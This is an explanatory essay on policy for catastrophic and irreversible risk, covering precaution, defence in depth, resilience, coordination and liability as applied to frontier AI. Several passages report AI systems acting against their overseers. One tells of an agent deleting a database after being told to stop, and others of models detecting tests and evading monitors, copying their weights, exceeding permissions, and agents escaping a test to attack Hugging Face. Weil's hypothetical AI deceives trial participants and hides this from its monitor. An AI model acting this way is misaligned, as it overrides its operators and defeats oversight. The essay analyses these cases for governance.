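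Weitzman had anticipated the objection about limits. He argued that capping the loss removes the infinity but leaves a large number that depends on where the analyst puts the cap, and that nobody has a good reason for choosing one cap over another. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the formalism. Nordhaus accepted that extreme events sometimes matter enormously, so the two were closer than the word "dismal" suggests. An analyst can act on this agreement by reporting how a recommendation changes as the assumed worst loss grows. If the recommendation hardly changes, the dispute over caps does not matter for that decision.

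### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and diplomats approached the same problem with less mathematics, through the precautionary principle. It grew out of West German policy on air pollution and dying forests in the 1970s, and many treaties now include some version of it. The versions differ so much that two supporters of the principle may disagree about almost every decision.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' 1992 Earth Summit. It is close to what Bostrom called the principle's core wisdom, but it covers only cost-effective measures. Governments may still weigh the costs, but they should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Most people already behave this way when they buy a smoke detector without knowing whether their house will catch fire.

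Strong versions of the precautionary principle require much more than weak ones. Under the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, activities "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand their possible harmful effects. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, wanted anyone proposing a risky activity to bear the burden of proof. Between the weak and strong versions, a regulator may require a margin of safety, or the best available protective technology, without banning the activity.

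The strongest version would ban the technology in the worked example until its developer showed that it carried no appreciable risk, even if the government could withdraw the technology after a loss of 100, in which case deploying it is clearly the better choice. France's Charter for the Environment is closer to the logic of option value. It requires authorities to take temporary measures in proportion to the risk and also to assess that risk, so they must learn more about it during the delay.

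Cass Sunstein, an American law professor and a critic of the strong version of the precautionary principle, proposed narrower principles for cases where he thought extra caution made sense. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) describes his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which covers irreversible harm whose size and likelihood regulators do not know. Sunstein argues that regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent such harm later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. For example, a government might protect a wetland for ten years while biologists study it.

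In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives three reasons for taking special precautions against the worst case. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution has immediate costs but its benefits come much later. And regulators may be facing uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

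These principles still need a definition of irreversible harm. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something unique, such as a species. Uniqueness can be a reason to protect something even if nobody expects to learn more about it, so option value is not the only argument for preventing permanent loss.

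In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply to AI the idea of buying an option. They want governments to build regulatory capacity now and put off heavy restrictions until the need for them becomes clear. Governments would protect whistleblowers, develop their own ability to test models, write legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and require companies to report on their models. Winter and Bullock expect this to cost taxpayers money but place little burden on companies. They reject strict precaution because it might drive development to countries with less oversight and offers little guidance on what to regulate when nobody understands the risk.

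In the worked example, their proposal resembles deploying now while paying for the ability to withdraw the technology after a loss of 100. Deploying with that ability is worth 27.4 and waiting is worth 14.7, so the ability would be worth up to 12.7. But it has to work before the loss becomes permanent. Even excellent reports about a dangerous model don't help a government if it lacks the legal power to stop the model or if copies have already spread.

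### Planning for the worst case

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, a government cannot calculate expected values. One alternative is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst result of deploying the technology is a loss of 1,000 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so a government following maximin would wait.

A regulator following the maximin rule would wait even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or if it would learn nothing by waiting, because the rule ignores both probabilities and possible gains. The economist John Harsanyi objected that nobody who took the rule seriously could ever cross a street, since a car might hit them.

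John Rawls, who made maximin famous, agreed that it is usually a poor guide. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that it makes sense in unusual circumstances, when people cannot reliably estimate probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and face intolerable possible results from the other options. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who applied these conditions to environmental policy in 2006, added that the feared outcome must be realistic, not merely imagined.

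Maximin is defensible when all these conditions hold, which is rare. A regulator with a well-supported probability estimate of 2% should use that estimate instead of maximin. A country that is comfortable without a new technology may care little about the extra benefit, but a patient whose disease it might cure will care a great deal. The cautious option must also have a tolerable worst case, which critics of precaution think its supporters often forget.

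### Objections to precaution

A government that refused every serious risk would have to reject every option, because doing nothing can be dangerous too. A government that withholds a new vaccine because of possible side effects leaves people exposed to the disease. One that closes nuclear power stations may burn more coal. Wiener warned that a precaution against one catastrophe may even cause another.

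Deploying now can be better than waiting if it would prevent a separate danger. Suppose that, in the worked example, immediate deployment would also remove a 1% chance of losing 1,000 during the first period. Waiting would then carry an additional expected loss of 10, which reduces its value from 14.7 to 4.7, less than the 9.4 from deploying now. A chance of just over 0.5% would be enough to reverse the decision.

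Sunstein and other critics use this objection against the strong version of the precautionary principle. It succeeds against that version, which considers the risks of acting but ignores the risks of holding back.

This objection does not defeat the weak version or option value, because both already require comparing courses of action. Where each course could end in catastrophe, a regulator has to compare how likely each catastrophe is and whether people could recover from it.

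Another objection is that the forgone benefits and costs of regulation can also be irreversible. For example, a patient may die while regulators study a drug that could have helped. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that investment in equipment with only one use may be impossible to recover, and gives fishing fleets as the usual example. Fisher's factory owner had the same problem. If a rule would force companies to buy such equipment, a government that might later drop the rule has a reason to wait before imposing it.

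Irreversibility therefore does not always favour regulation. The analysis can account for this by counting permanent losses on both sides, as the worked example does when it subtracts the first period's benefit from the value of waiting. The loss from wasted equipment usually has a known maximum, while the loss from a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it may not. But the loss from delay grows if the wait lasts ten periods instead of one, and licences and bans have caused measurable losses of this kind.

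Max More, a philosopher who supports using technology to overcome human biological limits, based a rival rule, the proactionary principle, on forgone benefits. He argues that people seldom understood the most important inventions at first, so society should protect the freedom to experiment. Under his principle, anyone who proposes a restriction should justify it, count the opportunities it would destroy, and keep it in proportion to the probability and size of the harm.

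A cost-benefit analyst could accept most of that. More and the Wingspread group mainly disagree about what to do when there is little evidence either way. The group would stop a technology until its developer proved it safe, while More would allow it until somebody justified stopping it. His rule suits technologies that people can withdraw, because the loss from wrongly allowing one is then 100 in the worked example. It works badly when losses are permanent, because the evidence that would justify a restriction may not appear until the disaster happens.

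The hardest objection to answer is that a tiny probability of a vast harm could justify almost anything. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If the loss of all consumption counts as infinitely bad, people should pay that amount even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. By the same reasoning, anyone could demand unlimited spending to prevent a catastrophe they had invented, as long as it was terrible enough.

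Nordhaus's solution is to treat the end of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. This stops the most absurd demands, though a very high finite value can still support some strange ones. A regulator can also ask for evidence of a mechanism that could cause the harm, and for a reason to think the precaution would make it less likely. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, those strikes should not affect the choice of policy. But requiring evidence could lead regulators to overlook a new risk, which may have little evidence behind it. The objection is also weaker when the probability is not tiny, since ordinary arithmetic is enough to justify concern about a 2% chance of losing 1,000.

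In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, tried to keep catastrophes within ordinary cost-benefit analysis. His definition, which Weitzman quotes, covers events that people believe are very unlikely but that would do enormous harm, so suddenly that they would seem to break with everything before them. Because the probability of such an event is often unknown, Posner suggested calculating the probability implied by what governments already spend. If a government spends $1 million a year to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, it is acting as though the annual probability were about one in a million. Experts who cannot name an exact probability may still be able to judge whether that figure is far too low.

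This method reveals a government's hidden assumption without requiring a precise forecast. But the division assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If the spending removes only a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at a probability of one in 100,000, so experts also have to judge how well the precaution works.

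## Which failures can be recovered from

The value of a precaution also depends on what would happen if it failed. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) presents a simple model based on this idea, with three layers of defence between a hazard and human extinction.

### Three layers of defence

Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe begins. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global once it has begun. Resilience in this model means that humanity survives a global catastrophe and eventually rebuilds, whereas the word usually means the ability to absorb a failure, keep functioning and recover. For an engineered virus, laboratory safety rules are part of prevention, quarantine is part of response, and isolated communities with stored food are part of resilience.

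A hazard causes extinction only if it gets through every layer:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If each is 0.1, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of them halves the chance of extinction to 0.0005.

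A government should therefore ask which layer's failure rate it can halve most cheaply. Once a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, *g* is close to 1 and little could reduce it, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. For most hazards, the first improvements to a layer are cheap and later ones cost more, so a government with a large budget should usually spend some of it on every layer.

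The formula is exact only if *g* and *e* describe a world in which the earlier layers have already failed. It is easier to estimate how often each layer fails in ordinary conditions and multiply the results, but this assumes that the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure, which reactor designers have studied for decades, breaks that assumption. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that defeats all three layers at once, and that otherwise each layer fails independently 10% of the time:

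0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

The risk is now eleven times the figure from the simple multiplication. Halving a single layer's ordinary failure rate lowers the total risk by only about 4.5%, while halving the chance of the shared cause lowers it by about 45%.

The deadliest accident in aviation, on Tenerife in 1977, shows how an event elsewhere can remove a safeguard. After a bomb at another airport, airliners diverted to the island and crowded its taxiways. Planes then had to taxi along the runway that others were using to take off, and two of them collided.

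AI safeguards could fail together for several reasons. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that could do this reliably might pass a safety test and later evade the monitoring meant to catch it, so one ability would weaken both prevention and response. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a trick that bypasses one company's safeguards and also works on other companies' similar systems before any of them has finished its own review. Companies that build their models in similar ways can't assume that their defences will fail independently.

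### Six AI failures

Recovery from an AI failure depends on whether people notice it in time and can stop it and repair the damage. The answers in this table are judgments, and they are much less certain in the later rows.

| Failure | Can people notice it in time? | Can they stop it? | Can they repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and biased decisions | Usually for fraud; bias may appear only when someone compares many decisions | Yes, though similar cases may continue | Mostly, through refunds, compensation and corrected decisions |
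| Contained network intrusion | Often, if the owner monitors the network | Yes, by disconnecting machines and cancelling passwords | Mostly, if clean backups exist; nobody can recall copied data |
| Published or stolen model weights | Publication is obvious; theft may not be | No, once enough people have copies | Defenders can limit the harm but cannot recover the copies |
| Engineered pandemic | Perhaps, if doctors detect the first cases | Only if the response outpaces the spread | Society may recover, but the dead cannot |
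| Agents that sustain themselves outside their developer's control | Uncertain, especially if they hide | Only if people can find and disable enough copies | Depends on the damage and on whether people regain control |
| Gradual loss of human influence | The signs are visible but have other explanations | Probably while people still hold power; less so later | Perhaps not, if nobody has the power to reverse it |

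Fraud is already common enough for regulators to learn from it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, cites an OECD database of AI incidents and hazards in the news. The database has about 2,700 records for 2024, 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. Some of the increase may reflect more press coverage. In one case, a fake video during Ireland's 2025 presidential election claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed it after people reported it.

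Biased decisions are harder to notice, because a person wrongly rejected by a computer seldom sees the results for everyone else. They can also be slow to put right. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, and the state was still compensating families years later. A court or a government could still repair much of the harm, so conventional regulation can deal with failures of this kind.

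A contained intrusion can also be repaired, as the July attack on Hugging Face could be. Repair depends on preparation. In July 2025 an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to stop making changes. The user recovered the data, and the platform then separated the databases used for development from those used by live businesses. Bengio and colleagues list similar measures against cyberattacks, such as dividing a network into sections so that an intruder cannot cross it, and keeping backups offline.

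The intrusion may not stay contained if the attacker is capable enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2026 that models could carry out multi-step attacks on practice networks when testers gave them instructions and network access. Those networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence about neglected networks than about well-guarded ones.

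Nobody can recall published model weights. Websites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but people who already have copies can strip out its safeguards and share it again. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once, but after publishing the weights, it can only offer a corrected version that users may not adopt. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Publishing a weak model may do almost no harm, while giving researchers and companies in poorer countries a model they could not afford to build.

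Stolen weights could be worse, because a company may keep its most capable models private and the thief would not have to keep any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. The most useful precautions are taken before release. For example, removing dangerous material from a model's training data can resist later tampering ten times better than safeguards added after training, although it may also remove useful knowledge.

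In an engineered pandemic, the response would have to move faster than the disease. If cases double every three days, they grow about fivefold during a one-week delay and 128-fold during a three-week delay. Early detection and plans that officials can use at once therefore help far more than the same effort a month later. Governments can also stockpile medicines and require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

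These defences might come under more strain if AI gave more people the necessary skills. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Specialised biological AI tools are often less protected. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary from a British think tank, reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that most of those were fully open-source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. High potential for misuse does not mean that an untrained person could make a pathogen, which also requires materials and laboratory work.

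Most of the evidence on self-sustaining AI agents comes from tests of separate skills. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o on tasks an agent would have to complete to copy itself and keep running. The models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were uneven. Bengio and colleagues found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require. In another laboratory study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights.

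In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems could not operate independently for long enough to cause a serious loss of control. That conclusion is becoming outdated, because the models tested in 2025 are old and the July attack happened five months after the report. According to the World Internet Conference, agents now complete much longer tasks, and in tests some models have exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop. No public evidence shows an agent paying for its own computers and evading removal for months. If an agent did this, switching off the developer's own servers would not end the incident.

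The evidence for a gradual loss of human influence is the most ambiguous. The Bank of Korea found that employment among South Koreans aged 15–29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. Losing work is also different from losing control over society.

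The World Internet Conference bases the response to a failure on how urgent the failure is and how widespread and reversible its consequences might be. Urgent but local harms such as fraud need quick containment, and slow, widespread changes need long-term monitoring. Where harm could be fast, widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous abilities before deployment and keep the means to shut the system down. The same kind of failure can belong to different groups. For example, a break-in at a small company is local, but one at a cloud provider could disable hospitals and banks at the same time.

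### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for relying mainly on resilience. They use "normal" to mean that people can remain in control of AI and that its effects will unfold over decades. The term includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a new AI method from building useful products with it, and from the widespread adoption of those products. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but a hospital then has to buy the product, retrain its staff, change its procedures and satisfy its regulators. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Society would therefore see many smaller failures before it depended on AI for its most important functions, much as Wildavsky expected people to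 discover hazards through limited trials.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it. A capable model with no access to a bank's payment system cannot empty its accounts. Companies can restrict a model's permissions, monitor its behaviour and install automatic cut-offs without first proving that it has good intentions. Engineers use similar controls on other machines they do not fully trust.

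They put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender's address and the links. Such defences work whichever model the fraudster used, even one with its safeguards removed.

They are therefore wary of policies that would keep powerful models in the hands of a few companies. Such policies would become harder to enforce as equally capable models became cheaper to build. They could also make society more fragile, because a flaw in one dominant model would affect everyone who relied on it, and fewer outsiders could study it. They think public money would be better spent on improving defences, collecting incident reports, protecting whistleblowers and giving governments more technical expertise. Most of these measures would help even if their forecast proved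 wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative. They do not claim to have proved it impossible, but they doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of such a loss of control well enough to justify drastic restrictions. Later in 2025, they published a list of shared conclusions with forecasters who expect much faster progress. One was that an AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it in the near future. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how soon such a system might exist, and not only about how well society copes with ordinary technology.

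Resilience also has the practical weakness that people seldom know how well it works. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on the effectiveness of most resilience measures against harm from AI. Industry-linked initiatives had made new commitments of tens of millions of dollars to resilience, while AI developers had announced hundreds of billions for data centres. Resilience may be a good strategy that governments and companies have barely tried.

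### When response is too slow

People who put prevention first reply that AI may combine features that make response unusually difficult. It can act faster than officials can respond, and it can be copied to thousands of suitable computers. Because it is general, it may also cause harm in a way that nobody thought to guard against. A factory accident has none of these features, and most infectious diseases have only the ability to spread.

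Slow adoption also offers less protection than it seems to. Mehta notes that companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Much existing regulation takes effect only when a product goes on sale. The agents in the July attack were still in testing, but they could cause harm before any hospital or bank adopted them because Hugging Face's servers were already connected to the internet.

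A hostile agent could also respond to the defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a deliberate attacker, unlike an asteroid, can anticipate people's plans for survival. An AI system that could plan well enough and had a goal that conflicted with its operators' wishes might disable backups and off switches early on. Current systems have shown only fragments of this behaviour, mostly in experiments, and nobody knows how far the results will apply to more capable ones.

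Resilience is the better main strategy if dangerous uses of AI continue to depend on things that are slow or scarce, such as laboratory skill, physical equipment and permission from institutions. Defenders would also need the best tools in time to use them, and small failures would have to come before large ones and resemble them closely enough for people to learn from them. Most importantly, people would have to come out of each failure still able to correct the next.

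The case for putting prevention first is stronger if a system can cause grave harm through connections that already exist, and if its copies spread faster than people can find them. It is stronger still if many systems share a weakness, or if the first serious failure could disable the institutions that would respond to it. These conditions don't have to be certain, since in the earlier worked example a 2% chance of danger was enough to justify waiting.

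Researchers can measure some of these conditions. For example, they can compare how quickly attackers exploit a software flaw with how quickly companies repair it, or test how long a copied agent keeps running when investigators try to remove it. AI will change the speed of both attack and repair, because the same model can help an attacker exploit a flaw and help a defender fix it. The answers may also differ by type of failure, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about fraud even if their critics are right about pandemics.

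### Harm without an event

Both sides mostly imagine a failure that happens at an identifiable time. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this leaves out an important path to catastrophe. She calls a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, a decisive risk. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

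In her main scenario, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, falling trust, economic disruption and violations of rights reinforce one another over years. A cyberattack on the power supply might then cause a collapse because people no longer trust official information and governments can no longer cooperate. In the three-layer model, the smaller harms would have raised *g* and *e* long before any alarm, so an investigator who blamed only the cyberattack would miss most of the cause.

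*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow loss of human influence that might happen without any sudden catastrophe. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy products, pay taxes and staff armies. If AI did most of this instead, they would depend on people less. For example, a state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might have less reason to listen to voters than one that taxed their wages.

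This could happen without any company or machine seeking power. Each firm might replace workers because its competitors had, and each government might automate decisions because the results were cheaper or better. People could try to use politics to protect themselves from economic changes, but AI systems might by then shape political debate too. By the time most people wanted to reverse the process, they might no longer be able to.

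Ex post regulation has difficulty with this kind of harm because there is no accident to investigate and no single defendant. Even a person who could show a loss might be unable to identify which of many decisions caused it. Ex ante regulation does not fit well either. A licensing authority examines one product at a time, and each may be safe and useful on its own. A capability threshold would miss the problem if the damage came from millions of people using moderately capable systems.

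The obvious objection is that societies have automated work for two centuries without losing control of their institutions. When machines replaced most farm labour, people moved into other jobs, and many countries gave far more people the vote over the same period. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced particular kinds of human work, whereas AI might eventually replace nearly all kinds and leave people with much less bargaining power. Their answer depends on how broad AI's abilities become, and it assumes that property and the vote would not be enough to protect people whose work nobody needed.

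The available evidence covers only the early steps of the process. The World Internet Conference describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in which an AI tutor that could simply give answers improved their results in practice sessions. When researchers took the tutor away, these students scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used it. People can therefore lose a skill, or fail to acquire it, while their measured performance rises. But the experiment does not show that whole societies will become dependent, and the schools could stop using that kind of tutor.

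The schools could still change course, which suggests how governments might approach gradual harm. They could watch for signs of declining human influence, such as how often officials overrule automated decisions and how much public revenue still comes from people's work. They could also keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI. These measures cost money every year and may never prove their worth, as with the flood defences for which voters gave politicians no credit. They preserve option value, but only if governments begin while they still have the power to act on what they find.

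### What companies plan after prevention fails

A company's safety policy could cover all three layers, but most policies concentrate on prevention. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies have given much more attention to testing models and restricting their release than to planning a joint response with others to a serious failure. Companies monitor their models after release, and some have promised to withhold a model if its safeguards are inadequate, but these plans mostly concern one company's decisions about categories of danger it has already named.

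Some plausible incidents fall between those categories. A cyberattack might disable safety systems in a biological laboratory, for example, or a model might copy itself out of a company's servers but fail to improve itself. Nobody has agreed who would take charge, which other companies would need to know, or whether cloud providers should shut down accounts, so responders would be discussing these questions for the first time during the emergency.

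Other assessments are consistent with this. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety policies of twelve companies and found that, for loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do rather than protections they had ready. Most also scored close to zero on plans to identify previously unknown risks. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that governments' emergency response and cross-border exercises lagged behind their other preparations. Both assessments used public documents, so they could have missed confidential plans, although a confidential plan is little use to another company that has to act on it.

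Mengesha explains the gap mainly through incentives. A company that pays for emergency staff or agrees to slow down bears the cost, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. Companies may also prefer vague commitments because precise ones would limit their choices later. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder too. In laboratory games about climate change, players often avoided disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the danger point was. AI companies disagree about where the danger lies, and they cannot see how their rivals would react to it.

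Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would describe possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential infrastructure and government agencies would each file a response plan. A cloud provider might state what evidence would make it suspend a customer's computers, how quickly it could do so and which staff would be available. The authority would check the plans for gaps and contradictions between them, and test them in exercises. It could keep sensitive details confidential.

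Companies that filed good plans might receive lighter inspections or access to public computing facilities. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions set in their plans were met. Other fields have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities use a common scale so that officials in different countries can quickly understand how serious an accident is.

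Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail in several ways. Companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or persuade the panel to leave out inconvenient scenarios. Officials might mistake a full set of documents for readiness. Rival countries would probably not share their plans, so Mengesha suggests starting with a single country, a group of companies or a pair of allies. Even an imperfect arrangement could help each participant learn what some of the others intended to do. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, so its benefits remain a prediction.

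Better coordination would help most with intrusions, pandemics and the early stages of an AI agent's escape, when speed matters and people can still act. It could not recall model weights once they were published. Mengesha proposes it as an addition to prevention, which he accepts should still come first for existential risks. He argues that even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, and that the companies and governments involved have done too little to prepare for such failures.

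## Liability and insurance for losses too large to pay

Liability is the oldest remedy for the weak incentives that Mengesha described. If a court will make a company pay for the harm it causes, the company can save money by preventing that harm.

Suppose a company sells 100,000 gas heaters, and a weak valve will cause fires in ten of them. If the company must pay $300,000 in damages for each fire, it can expect to pay $3 million. A better valve that adds $10 to each heater would cost $1 million in all, so the company will fit it even if no official requires it. It will not fit a valve that adds $50, because that would cost $5 million. As long as the damages cover everything the victims lose, the more expensive valve would also cost society more than it saves.

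Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, expressed this trade-off as a formula in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986):

total cost = *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

Here *x* is what the company spends on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* is the loss if one happens. The total is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. A company that has to pay all of *L* faces the same total as society, so it has a reason to choose the level of care that is best for everyone.

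### Choosing between liability and regulation

Governments could also tell the company which valve to fit. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each method costs to administer. This table applies them to the heater and to a catastrophe caused by a frontier AI model. The entries for AI are judgments.

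| Factor | Defective heater | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The maker knows its valves better than an official does, which favours liability | The developer knows its model better than officials do, but nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, which favours liability only weakly |
| Can the company pay? | Usually, from its assets or insurance, which favours liability | No, which favours regulation |
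| Would victims sue? | Usually, because the burnt heater identifies its maker, which favours liability | Perhaps not, if they cannot trace the harm to one model or the courts no longer work, which favours regulation |
| What does it cost to administer? | Courts deal only with the few heaters that cause fires, while inspectors would have to check them all, which favours liability | Officials would supervise only a few developers, at a small cost compared with the possible loss, which favours regulation |

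Some factors matter more than others. A company that could never pay the damages, for example, has little to fear from a lawsuit, however much it knows about its product.

In an earlier version of the same paper, Shavell (1983) concluded that the law mostly follows this pattern, with liability as the main control on everyday accidents and regulators directly restricting activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. In a companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both methods is generally better than using either alone, because regulators make mistakes about risk and companies sometimes escape paying for harm.

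### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay. Such a company will treat any loss larger than its assets as though it were equal to them. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The company may build a plant that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on making it safe.

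The gap can be enormous for an AI catastrophe. Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets deploys a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year:

expected loss = $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion

most the developer can expect to pay = $200 billion ÷ 10,000 = $20 million

The developer's expected damages are therefore only 2% of the expected loss. If a $100 million safety programme would halve the chance of the catastrophe, it would prevent an expected loss of $500 million but save the developer only $10 million in expected damages. A developer that considered only damages would not fund it. Even if the developer had assets of $1 trillion, the programme would save it only $50 million.

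Developers have reasons to be careful even without liability. A catastrophe would affect their managers and staff too, and some of them care about the public. But competition can weaken these reasons.

How much the problem matters also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell showed that a judgment-proof company may take more care under negligence, because reasonable care frees it from liability entirely. Suppose the safety programme costs $15 million and courts would regard it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the programme saves the developer only $10 million, so the developer refuses it. Under negligence, it saves the whole $20 million, so the developer buys it. If the programme cost $100 million, the developer would refuse it under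 either rule.

### Making smaller cases pay for larger risks

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes a way to make developers pay for catastrophes that would bankrupt them. He accepts that no court could collect damages after such an event, and that the courts might no longer be working. He would therefore have courts collect the money beforehand, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse. In those cases, courts would add punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to account for the catastrophe that did not happen.

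In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its operators and from another AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Dividing that loss among the participants would give each another $20 million in punitive damages.

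That award gives the developer the right incentive only if a smaller case was certain to happen. If there was only a one in ten chance of a smaller case, the developer could have expected to pay a tenth of the award, or $200 million. To represent the whole risk, a court would have to divide the expected loss by the chance of a case in which it could collect:

punitive award = expected uninsurable loss ÷ chance of a smaller case

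In the earlier example, the expected loss is $1 billion. If the chance of a smaller case is 1%, the award must be $1 billion ÷ 0.01 = $100 billion, which a developer with $200 billion in assets could pay. If the chance is below 0.5%, the award exceeds the developer's assets and the judgment-proof problem returns. The remedy therefore depends on smaller cases being much more common than catastrophes, at least fifty times as common in this example.

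American courts would find such awards hard to accept. Weil notes that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases, and that judges are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the victim's loss. The punitive damages in his example are 200 times the participants' losses. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional. But in 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. State courts or legislatures could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not a constitutional limit.

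Developers might also respond by preventing only the smaller cases. Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a smaller case from 1% to 0.1% by filtering out embarrassing mistakes, without making a catastrophe less likely. With an award of $100 billion, its expected damages would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. Weil acknowledges this possibility, and also that developers may take too much risk if they expect few warnings, but he sees no strong reason to think either is likely. Their likelihood is hard to judge without more cases, and an AI system that could hide its behaviour until it was able to do serious damage might produce few of them.

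### Whether liability should come first

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which gives tort law a useful but subsidiary role. Tort law lets people sue for injuries caused by wrongful or dangerous conduct. It already applies to AI developers, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. One of the paper's hypothetical cases is a computer worm that escapes from a company's test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The paper came out two years before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

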